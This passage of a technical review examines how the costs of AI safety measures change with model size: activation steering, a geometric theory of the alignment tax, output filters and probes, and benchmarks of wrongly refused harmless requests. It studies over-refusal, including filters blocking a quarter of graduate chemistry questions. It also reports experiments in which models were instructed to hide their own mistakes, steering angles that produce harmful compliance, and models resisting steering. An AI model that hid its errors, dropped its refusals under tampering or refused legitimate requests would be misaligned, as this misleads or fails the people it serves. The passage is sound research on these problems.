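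The largest model with detailed results is Llama 3.3 70B. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed it to behave badly and used steering to counteract those instructions. In the honesty test, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and was told to hide it from the person affected. In the compassion test, it was told to be dismissive of people in distress.

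They compared three methods. The fixed method adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary between good and bad behaviour. The target method moves all of these tokens to one set point, while the mirror method moves tokens further the deeper they lie on the wrong side. A language-model judge gave the scores in the first and third columns of results, which are out of 100.

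| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

The 16-point loss under the target method shows that a model with 70 billion parameters can still lose a lot of general ability. The same method preserved general ability in the smaller Qwen3.6 27B, although it raised honesty less there, from 31 to 66. The mirror method reduced Llama's general ability the least, but part of its advantage may come from weaker steering, since it restored less honesty than the other two methods.

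Steering had side effects that MMLU doesn't measure. With the fixed method, conversations became more repetitive over several turns. At twice the chosen strength, compassion steering lengthened the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, which would cost an operator more.

Steering adds almost no time to generation. Llama 3.3 70B needed 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with it, a difference within the measurement noise. Steering changes the activations at only one of the model's 80 layers, so any computation it adds is tiny compared with running the model.

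### Interference in small models

There is some evidence that very small models are more fragile. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations towards or away from refusal instead of adding a vector, which keeps the activations' length the same. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, rotating in 10-degree steps around a full circle.

When Vu and Nguyen rotated all activations, the models with 7 billion parameters or more wrote coherent text at every angle. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, with refusal phrases appearing in other languages. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to interference, in which rotating one feature disturbs others because a small model has less room to keep them separate.

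They also tried rotating only activations that already pointed towards refusal. This kept the text much closer to normal, but at angles between 160° and 280°, Qwen2.5 3B still lost accuracy on all the benchmarks. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an angle of 20° produced refusals and 200° produced compliance with harmful requests. If angles have similar effects in the smaller model, its worst losses came at angles that no one would use for safety.

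The pattern suggests a threshold between 3 and 7 billion parameters, with no visible improvement above it. The models were compared at equal steering angles, but the same angle may have changed behaviour more in some models than in others. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, too few to detect small losses.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

An operator can avoid most side effects by leaving steering off for ordinary requests. In this approach, called conditional steering, a detector checks each request, often by reading the model's activations, and switches steering on only if the request looks harmful. O'Brien and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work which found that constantly steering towards refusal lowered performance.

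The average loss on harmless requests is then f × c, where f is the share of them that trigger steering by mistake and c is the average loss when steering is on. Applying this to Phi-3 Mini with the refusal feature at 10 gives:

| Harmless requests that trigger steering | Added refusals of harmless prompts | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (always on) | 34.6 points | 10.2 points |
| 10% | 3.5 points | 1.0 point |
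| 1% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Conditional steering gives up some protection in return. If the detector catches 90% of harmful prompts, the model refuses 87.4% of them, compared with 90.7% when steering is always on.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely on all harmless requests. Real detectors probably make more mistakes on requests that resemble harmful ones. A toxicologist might then get much worse answers while someone asking for recipes sees no change, and this difference would not show up in the average. Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it switches on steering. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will switch on steering for about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one.

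Whether the average loss falls with scale depends on both f and c. Larger models may make f smaller, since Bai and colleagues found that harmful requests became easier to detect from activations as models grew. But size doesn't guarantee a good detector. The target method also steered conditionally, checking every token, yet it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 16 points. The activations for ordinary exam questions often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method steered them unnecessarily.

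The size of the correction made this mistake harmful. Herbster and colleagues had set the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. They calculated the standard deviation from whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. The target method moved every flagged token that far, including tokens just over the boundary. The mirror method moves a token by 2a(m − ρ), where a is the strength, m is the boundary and ρ is the token's position. With a strength of 4 and the boundary at 0, a token at −0.1 moves by only 0.8, while one at −3 moves by 24. A detector that errs mainly on borderline cases therefore does less harm when the correction grows with the token's distance from the boundary.

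### Large models that recover while being steered

A large model can sometimes resist steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain ordinary tasks while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability.

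To compare models at roughly equal effect, the researchers set the strength of each steering feature so that first attempts at an answer averaged 30 points out of 100. They counted how often a model openly started again and improved its answer. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 3.8% of about 4,900 responses. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

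McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size from those of architecture or training. Only one model recovered often enough to stand out, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did no better than much smaller models. The count also excludes any model that returned to the subject without announcing it.

Much of the recovery seems to come from the model reading its own off-topic text. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and the answer nearly always improved. Under steering, it restarted only 2% to 3% of the time, and the answer improved in about half of those cases. Reading the text doesn't explain all of the recovery, though, because after a restart the steered model stayed on topic better than its recent words alone would predict.

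Recovery could help a large model resist an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it could also weaken refusal steering. An operator might then increase the steering strength to compensate, causing more side effects. This risk is hard to judge from these results, because a refusal is a sensible reply to a dangerous request and may not prompt the model to correct itself as an irrelevant topic does. Recovery also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. They suggest that a prompt might also suppress recovery where an operator wants the steering to stay effective.

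## Do larger models have more room for safety? A geometric account

Steering experiments show no clear decline in side effects as models grow, but one theory gives a reason to expect it. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) treats safety and each ability as directions in a model's activation space and works out how much they overlap. Part of the overlap is accidental and should shrink in larger models, while the rest comes from the tasks themselves and stays. Nobody seems to have tested the theory directly, and related experiments suggest that simple overlap accounts for only part of steering's side effects.

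### Safety and ability as arrows

A list of two activations can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the same rules for lengths and angles apply to a list of d activations, where d is the model's width. Steering adds one arrow to another. Young assumes that safety improves fastest when the activations move in one direction, and that each ability has its own direction.

Suppose an ability's direction points east and the safety direction points 60 degrees north of east. A steering vector of length 1 along the safety direction moves the activations 0.5 east and 0.87 north. Young's tax rate, tau, is the square of the eastward part, which is 0.25 here. With several abilities, tau is the squared length of the steering vector's projection onto the space that the ability directions span. Tau is 0 if the safety direction is perpendicular to every ability direction and 1 if it lies within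 their space.

An operator who wants to leave the ability unchanged has to steer due north, which is 30 degrees off the safety direction, so a vector of the same length achieves only 87% of the safety gain. By Pythagoras's theorem, the share of the safety gain available without changing the ability is always √(1 − tau).

The operator can also accept some loss of ability. Young proves that the best available combinations of safety and ability lie on an ellipse. Suppose the angle between the two directions is 120 degrees instead of 60, so that increasing safety reduces the ability. Steering along the safety direction then gives the full safety gain but moves the activations 0.5 backwards along the ability direction. Turning the vector 15 degrees toward the ability direction keeps 97% of the gain and cuts the backward movement to 0.26.

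### Why the overlap should shrink with width

The link to model size comes from how much room a high-dimensional space has:

1. The safety direction has length 1. Measured along d perpendicular axes, its squared components add up to 1, so on average each is 1/d.
2. An ability unrelated to safety has no reason to line up with it, so their squared overlap is also typically about 1/d.
3. If there are m′ such abilities, roughly perpendicular to one another, together they contribute about m′/d.
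4. Abilities that really have something in common with safety contribute a fixed amount, tau_0, which depends on the data and not on d.

Adding these up gives

tau ≈ tau_0 + m′/d

Young's theorem gives only the rate at which the crowding term shrinks, m′/d, so the term could be a constant multiple of m′/d. For randomly placed directions, the constant is 1.

Young's example of the fixed part is persuasive writing, which uses the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling the reader's beliefs and anticipating objections. Similarly, much of advanced chemistry applies to both useful and dangerous compounds. A wider model can't separate safety from these abilities, because the tasks overlap. Young concludes that optimists and pessimists about scale may both be right, but about different abilities.

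The table shows an invented case with tau_0 = 0.05. In the upper rows, 200 abilities overlap with safety only through crowding. In the last two rows, the number of these abilities grows in proportion to d, reaching 1,600 in the widest model.

| Width d | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding term, 200/d | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Tau | 0.245 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
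| Safety gain available at no cost | 87% | 92% | 95% | 96% |
| Tau if m′ grows with d | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Safety gain available at no cost | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Even in the favourable case, larger models have only a modest advantage. To get the full safety gain without affecting the model's abilities, the operator has to lengthen the steering vector by 15% in the narrowest model and by 4% in the widest.

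m′ stays fixed if the operator wants to protect the same list of skills at every model size. If the operator also wants to protect everything new that a larger model can do, m′ rises, and the decline can slow, stop or reverse.

The formula breaks down when m′ reaches d. The ability directions can then fill the whole space, which makes tau equal to 1 and leaves no unused direction to steer in. This limit is a problem for the theory because crowding arises when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The theory therefore predicts safety without loss of ability only if the abilities worth protecting are far fewer than the features the model represents.

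### Evidence on crowding

The best evidence that crowding eases with width comes from Liu, Liu and Gore's *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They examined the matrix that turns a model's final activations into logits, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Across four model families, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width.

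*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that these measurements describe the output matrix and don't identify the mechanism in the rest of the network, where steering acts. Randomly placed vectors would also show a 1/d decline.

Liu and colleagues also trained small artificial models, in which common features ended up nearly perpendicular to each other while rare ones kept larger overlaps. These overlaps do not necessarily shrink as width increases, so the crowding term may be too optimistic for safety-relevant features that are rare in the training text.

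Width also grows much more slowly than parameter count. Liu and colleagues estimate that parameter count in the Chinchilla models rises as d^2.52, so the eightfold increase in width in the table would take about 190 times as many parameters. They note that developers seem to add mainly layers above 70 billion parameters. Even below that size, a larger model isn't always wider. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models both have a width of 5,120, so the crowding term gives the larger one no advantage.

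The overlaps researchers find between steering vectors are usually far too large to be due to chance. The cosine between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular, and *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) calculates that for random directions it has a standard deviation of only 0.016 to 0.020 in models with widths of 2,560 to 4,096. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the paper's four steering vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other.

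*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) isolated the part of each steering vector that weakens a model's safety. For three behaviours in three models, the cosines between these parts ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. Some overlap is expected because all these vectors had related purposes, but it belongs in tau_0, and a wider model wouldn't remove it.

Other results also point to a substantial fixed part. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that refusal steering affected social behaviours most in each of three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, whereas accidental overlaps would probably differ between separately trained models. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) gives a reason to expect real overlap: a model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, and that understanding is a general ability. The paper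 also describes earlier work that found no clear evidence of a subspace devoted only to safety.

### Removing the overlap removes only some of the side effects

If Young's geometry is right, an operator can avoid a side effect by subtracting the overlapping part of the steering vector. Li and colleagues tried this in reverse. They steered six models towards behaviours unrelated to refusal and measured how this changed the success rate of simple attacks on the models' safety.

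In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85% or more of the variation in its effect on one type of attack, but in the 3-billion-parameter model it explained only 2%.

Subtracting the overlap helped much less than this suggests. Across three test conditions, it reduced the average change in attack success by 19.8% in both the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and by 19.1% in the 32-billion one. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve several directions, of which they removed only one, and that later layers may recreate the component they subtracted.

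*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the second explanation. It found that changing one refusal direction can alter how strongly a model expresses another, even when the two are perpendicular. So a tau of zero at one layer doesn't guarantee that steering there won't reduce performance.

Subtracting a better-chosen direction may still work. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* learned a separate direction to remove from each steering vector. For a vector that made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model more sycophantic, removing the learned direction brought the average attack success rate below the baseline. Removing the average of the directions learned for three other behaviours didn't fully restore safety. This suggests that directions with few side effects exist, but that finding them takes more than measuring one angle.

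Overlap may also do more harm in larger models, in which case the total side effect could hold steady or grow even as the overlap shrinks. In Li and colleagues' results, the effect on attack success per unit of cosine was about 125 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 181 in the 14-billion one and 193 in the 32-billion one. However, this comparison accounts for the angles of the steering vectors but not their lengths, so longer vectors in the larger models could produce the same trend.

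### Straight lines, small changes and a missing sign

Young's theory treats concepts as linear directions and applies only to small changes. A small enough change affects a test score roughly in proportion to its size, however the score responds to larger changes. Strong steering goes well beyond that range, as the sudden collapse of Phi-3 Mini's scores showed.

Young developed the theory for safety training, but in one respect it suits steering better. Training shifts the activations by a different amount for each input, so Young has to use the average shift, whereas a fixed steering vector is the same for every input. The results still describe average performance and don't cover an attacker who searches for the worst case.

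The square in the definition of tau also removes the sign of the change in ability. Safety directions at 60 and 120 degrees to an ability both give a tau of 0.25, but steering along the first improves the ability and steering along the second harms it. Tau therefore can't distinguish an alignment tax from the alignment bonus that Bai and colleagues reported. Young's derivation of the ellipse keeps the sign, but one of the predictions based on it uses the square.

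The sign also matters elsewhere in the theory. Young proves that if better reasoning makes a model more helpful but less harmless, holding reasoning fixed improves the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, because optimizing for one can no longer change reasoning in a way that hurts the other.

Young shows that the theory fits five earlier findings, including the success of training methods that restrict changes to directions perpendicular to a model's abilities. Young presents this fit as consistency, not as evidence. A theory devised after the results were known can be expected to fit them, and other theories might fit them too.

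### A test that nobody seems to have run

Young proposes measuring the tax rate separately for each task across a family of models:

1. In each model, before any safety training, find the safety direction and the direction that most improves each task.
2. Square the cosine between the two to get the task's own tax rate.
3. Plot this rate against d.

As d grows, the performance cost of safety constraints should fall towards zero on tasks that overlap with safety only through crowding, but level off at a positive value on tasks with a real overlap.

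No published study seems to have done this. Canale found no paper that directly measures how the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with model size. The nearest work is *Lying Is Just a Phase*, which links width to a conflict between truthfulness and commonsense reasoning. It compared test scores and also measured how closely the two abilities' internal representations align in 40 models, finding a median cosine of 0.52 per attention head. That covers only one pair of abilities, whereas Young's test needs a tax rate for each task. Training also evidently matters as well as width, since the size at which the conflict ended ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another, and two families trained on curated data never showed the conflict.

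To make Young's test convincing, researchers would also have to steer each model to the same refusal rate and check that tasks with higher tax rates lose more accuracy. For a single unrelated task, the predicted tax rate is only about 0.001 at a width of 1,024 and 0.0001 at 8,192. Two random vectors would give the same values, so a rate that falls towards zero might mean only that the researchers had failed to find the true directions. Comparing models of equal width but different depth, like the two Qwen2.5 models, would help separate the effect of width from the effects of other changes that come with size.

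### Which constraints the theory covers

Refusal steering is the only one of the four kinds of constraint that the theory describes directly, because it adds a vector to the activations. The free share applies to the best possible vector, but the usual recipe isn't designed to avoid ability directions. An ordinary refusal vector may therefore cause large performance losses even in a model with plenty of free directions.

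Watermarks, token masks and guided decoding affect later activations only through the text they produce, so a low tau doesn't make a banned word available or a green-list substitution harmless. An output filter doesn't change the generating model's activations, so tau is irrelevant to how many harmless answers the filter blocks. The free directions in Young's theory differ from Fan's headroom, which depends on how hard the task is.

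## Output filters: running costs and wrongly blocked answers

An output filter of fixed size uses a smaller share of the total computation as the generating model grows. The share of harmless answers a filter blocks depends mostly on its own size, training and threshold. Filters that use the generating model's activations are a partial exception, because harmful content seems easier to detect in the activations of larger models.

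### Separate classifiers and probes

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built by fine-tuning language models to judge text. An input filter reads the user's request before the generator answers, and an output filter reads the answer as it appears. After every token, the output filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. The user keeps the text already shown but never sees the rest, even if the complete answer would have been harmless.

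A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses activations the generator has already computed:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for the current token, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The program multiplies the matching entries of w and h and sums the results, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. A probe measures how far the activations already point along a direction, whereas steering adds a direction to them. A probe can stop an answer by itself or send the conversation to a separate classifier for further checking.

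Both kinds of filter check an answer many times, and one false alarm is enough to stop it. Suppose a filter checks every token, and each check on a harmless answer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. An answer of 600 tokens then has a 0.06% chance of being stopped, and one of 20,000 tokens has a 2% chance. Checks on neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the risk would grow more slowly with length, but the long outputs of reasoning models still create more chances for a false alarm.

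*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by averaging a probe's raw scores over several tokens. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the high score alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of −3.25 gives only 4%.

They also changed how training penalises mistakes. Each training conversation has one label, although a harmful conversation may begin innocently. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on any opening that harmful and harmless conversations share. Their method gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so it penalises confident false alarms heavily and barely penalises low scores on the innocent opening of a harmful conversation.

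### The computation a filter adds

A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A filter with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations for each token it reads, whatever the size of the generator.

| Generator's parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token without a filter | 16 billion | 140 billion | 800 billion |
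| Added by an 8-billion-parameter filter | 100% | 11% | 2% |
| Added by a filter one tenth the generator's size | 10% | 10% | 10% |

As with the small guides used in decoding, the share falls only while a small filter remains good enough.

Larger generators reduce a filter's relative overhead less when they are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a 400-billion-parameter generator uses only 17 billion parameters per token, the 8-billion-parameter filter adds about 47% to the compute per token, compared with 2% if the generator used all its parameters.

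Counting operations also overstates a filter's cost in money. A filter can process many tokens of existing text at once, while a generator produces its answer one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Sharma and colleagues therefore used the prices Anthropic charges for its models to estimate the overhead at 23.7%.

Nearly all of that overhead came from reading the input. In a sample of 1,000 real conversations, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer was 607. Both filters were fine-tuned versions of the same model, so the input filter accounted for about 97% of the overhead. The output filter alone would have added about 0.7% overhead. An output filter loses this advantage if it also has to read the conversation to make sense of the answer.

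Probes add almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a generator with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need 8 billion. The probe's share of the computation also falls as the generator gets wider. A typical generator with L layers of width d has roughly 12·L·d² parameters and so needs 24·L·d² operations per token, while the probe needs 2·L·d. The ratio of probe operations to generator operations is 1/(12d), or about 0.002% at a width of 4,096.

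### Wrongly blocked chemistry questions

Sharma and colleagues based their filters on a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics. They used a language model to generate examples of each, then fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. The version with the most detailed cost figures covered only chemical weapons and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model.

The filters raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic described the rise as not statistically significant. But a filter can only add refusals, so the size of the increase matters more than whether it is statistically significant. With 19 added refusals, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

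The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Material | Blocked by the filters |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chatbot users' conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

The generator had already refused 3.6% of the users' chemistry conversations, so the filters nearly doubled the total. The high rate on graduate-level questions suggests that the filters did not reliably distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

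Sharma and colleagues trained filters of different sizes, set each to 20% robustness, and found that larger filters generally produced fewer false positives on both sets of exam questions. They conclude that the errors come from the filter's limited ability, which a larger filter can overcome. Comparing filters at equal robustness is more informative than comparing them at a single threshold. However, the filters in use stopped over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in the main test, so the trend at 20% may not carry over to the settings that operators need.

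This trend concerns filter size, so a larger generator behind the same filter doesn't benefit from it. It could even do worse, because people ask harder questions as generators improve, and an unchanged filter may face more text it can't classify reliably. An operator might then have to choose between keeping the filter small, so that it takes a shrinking share of the computation, and enlarging it to limit false positives.

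Training and thresholds can still matter more than size. An early prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured catching harmful answers and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version for a similar range of weapons used the smaller Haiku model and had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. For that version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted topics, added training data and adjusted the thresholds. They also found that filters worked better when they started from a model without safety training. A safety-trained model may, for example, already treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, even if the filter is meant to catch only chemical weapons.

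### Checking most conversations with a probe

The successor system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and runs its expensive filter on only a small part of the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computation for filtering, relative to the older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% |
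| One filter that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a separate filter if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving from the last design follows from how much text each part has to read. If running the larger filter on all traffic costs 1 unit:

1. The small filter is about a third as large, so running it on everything costs 0.33.
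2. It sends about 10% of traffic to the larger filter, which adds 0.10 and brings the total to 0.43.
3. The probe costs almost nothing and sends on about 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055.

The result is about an eighth of 0.43, matching the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. If the 8-billion-parameter filter from the earlier table checked only 5.5% of traffic, it would add 5.5% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter generator, 0.6% for a 70-billion-parameter generator and 0.1% for a 400-billion-parameter one.

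The second check also prevents many wrong refusals. If the system refused whenever the probe flagged a conversation, it would refuse in about one in 18 conversations. Instead, it combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the separate filter's, weighted at 45%, and refuses in about one in 2,000. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the filter tend to make different mistakes.

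Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 3.5% in the table is a share of the older filters' computation, so the two figures don't conflict.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025, in which the system scored live conversations without acting on them. Anthropic's reported 87% drop is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is only about a third relative to the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for their own version of the older design, and two other designs had slightly lower refusal rates. The four systems didn't all guard the same generator, so such small differences are weak evidence of which design is best. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the system was right to refuse.

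A low average rate of wrongly blocked answers can hide a higher rate in particular subjects. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate filters to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations. At that setting, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the filters did. The probe takes little compute to run, but it may interrupt scientists more often unless a second filter checks its decisions.

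### Probes on larger generators

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the best evidence that a larger generator can improve its own filter. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 pretrained models from five families and tested them on six tasks, including spotting false statements, harmful requests and breaches of a content policy. The examples came in closely matched pairs. In one pair, a harmful and a harmless request for a printer that makes passable banknotes differed only in whether they asked for real money or stage money.

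They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. This is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of examples, one of each label, in the wrong order, so guessing gives 0.5. With a million labelled examples, the error followed

E(N) = A × N^−α

where N is the generator's size in billions of parameters. For false statements and the seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. The measured error fell from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest, and each doubling of size lowered the fitted error by about 14%.

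With fewer labels, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels, and B was 3,400 for these models. The last fraction is the part of the distance between guessing and the best achievable error that the probe has yet to cover. For a 7-billion-parameter generator and 10,000 labels, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The best achievable error, E(N), is 0.15 × 7^−0.22, or 0.098.
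2. The distance from guessing is 0.5 − 0.098 = 0.402.
3. The fraction left to cover is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 2.65), or 0.114.
4. The predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114 = 0.144.

The same formula gives these errors at other sizes:

| Labels | 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

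These are approximations, since the formula's results differed from the measurements by 0.030 on average and 0.115 at worst. But they show that a larger generator gives a better probe from the same number of labels, and that its advantage is greater with 10,000 labels than with a million.

A probe on a larger generator also needs fewer labels to cover half the distance to its best achievable error. The number needed is B/√N. Running one example through the generator takes computation proportional to N, so the total computation for preparing a probe grows only as √N. This gives an exponent of 0.5 in Canale's burden formula, and preparing a probe takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows with the generator. An operator has to train a new probe for each new generator but can keep using a separate filter.

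Each doubling of model size lowered the error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in Ministral-3. The good fit means little for OLMo-3, which had only two sizes. As a stronger test, Wu and Wei used only the smaller models of a family to predict the error of the next larger one. Their predictions came within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A simpler method, which extended a line through the two largest of those smaller models, came within 0.02 in 54%.

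A probe's error can't be converted directly into a false-positive rate, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. For a rough estimate, suppose the scores of harmful and harmless examples form two bell curves of equal width. A probe with an error of 0.18 that catches 90% of the harmful examples would then flag about half of the harmless ones, while a probe with an error of 0.056 would flag 17%. If the operator instead allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless examples, the first probe would catch 4% of the harmful examples and the second 20%. These rates look poor because Wu and Wei deliberately made the examples hard to tell apart.

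The results may not carry over to real use, for two reasons. The generators had no assistant training, and that training changes a model's activations. Each task also used the same test examples for every generator size, while in practice larger generators write more sophisticated answers, which may be harder to judge. The results agree with the older finding by Bai and colleagues that harmful requests are easier to detect from the activations of larger models. They are good evidence that probes improve as the generator gets larger, but they don't show how many fewer harmless answers a deployed system would block.

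### Refusals trained into the generator

Even without a filter, a generator may refuse harmless requests because of its safety training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, tested this with about 1,100 requests that sound dangerous but have a safe answer. They also ran four older tests. The table shows the share of harmless requests that three Llama models refused:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
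|---|---|---|---|
| FalseReject | 48.1% | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| XSTest | 8.8% | 15.6% | 15.2% |
| PHTest | 11.6% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| OKTest | 21.0% | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| OR-Bench | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.3% |

Refusals fall steadily with size on OKTest, rise steadily on OR-Bench and show no steady trend on the other three benchmarks. The middle model comes from a later release than the other two, so its training may explain its low refusal rate on FalseReject. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama tested, complied with 78.4% of the FalseReject requests, more than any of the three larger models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusals do not vary consistently with size.

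The high rates on FalseReject partly reflect how the researchers chose the requests. They kept a request only if at least one of four models refused it, and two of the four were Llama models. The figures don't measure how often users are wrongly refused in everyday use.

Newer results show a clearer trend in some model families. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) combined four tests into a score out of 100, which is higher for models that refuse fewer harmless requests.

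| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 84.3, 90.0, 93.1, 94.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 26, 31 | 69.7, 72.3, 82.3, 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9, 27 | 69.0, 72.9, 78.5, 78.7, 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 81.9, 93.8, 90.3, 94.0 |

Scores rise with size in both Gemma families, level off at about 4 billion parameters in Qwen3.5, and are uneven in Llama. Training again seems to matter at least as much as size. The largest Gemma 4 model scored only one point higher than the smallest Gemma 3 model, despite being about 30 times as large.

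A model can refuse fewer harmless requests by refusing fewer requests of every kind. Across the 121 models that Deniz and colleagues tested, those that resisted attacks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. In Gemma 3, the score for resisting attacks fell from 53.5 in the smallest model to 48.0 in the largest, so part of the apparent improvement on harmless requests may come from looser safety. In Gemma 4, that score rose from 45.6 to 73.6 while wrong refusals also fell. The Gemma 4 result is better evidence that larger models can distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, although it comes from one family.

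An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how easily training data can reverse a size trend. They fine-tuned pretrained models on general instructions, then repeated the process with about 1,300 FalseReject examples added. The table gives the share of harmless requests in the separate FalseReject test that received full or partial help:

| | General instructions only | With FalseReject examples |
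|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.1% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.4% | 97.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.4% | 98.8% |

The larger model of each pair was less helpful than the smaller one with general instructions only, but more helpful with the additional examples. The models still handled nearly all the harmful requests safely when given the examples. Adding the examples raised the share of helpful answers by 26 to 41 percentage points, while the larger and smaller models differed by at most 9 points.

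### Filters for more subjects

More capable models may need filters for more subjects. Sharma and colleagues argue that safeguards against weapons questions matter more as models become more capable in those areas. A model too weak to help with a dangerous task hardly needs a filter for it. Each new ability that could cause serious harm may therefore add a subject to filter, along with a new group of harmless requests that the filter can block by mistake.

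Filtering more subjects need not add much computation. Developers can train one filter on several subjects, and even ten probes would take a tiny share of a large generator's computation. Wrong refusals could add up faster. Ten filters that each blocked 0.05% of harmless requests would together block 0.5% if no two blocked the same one.

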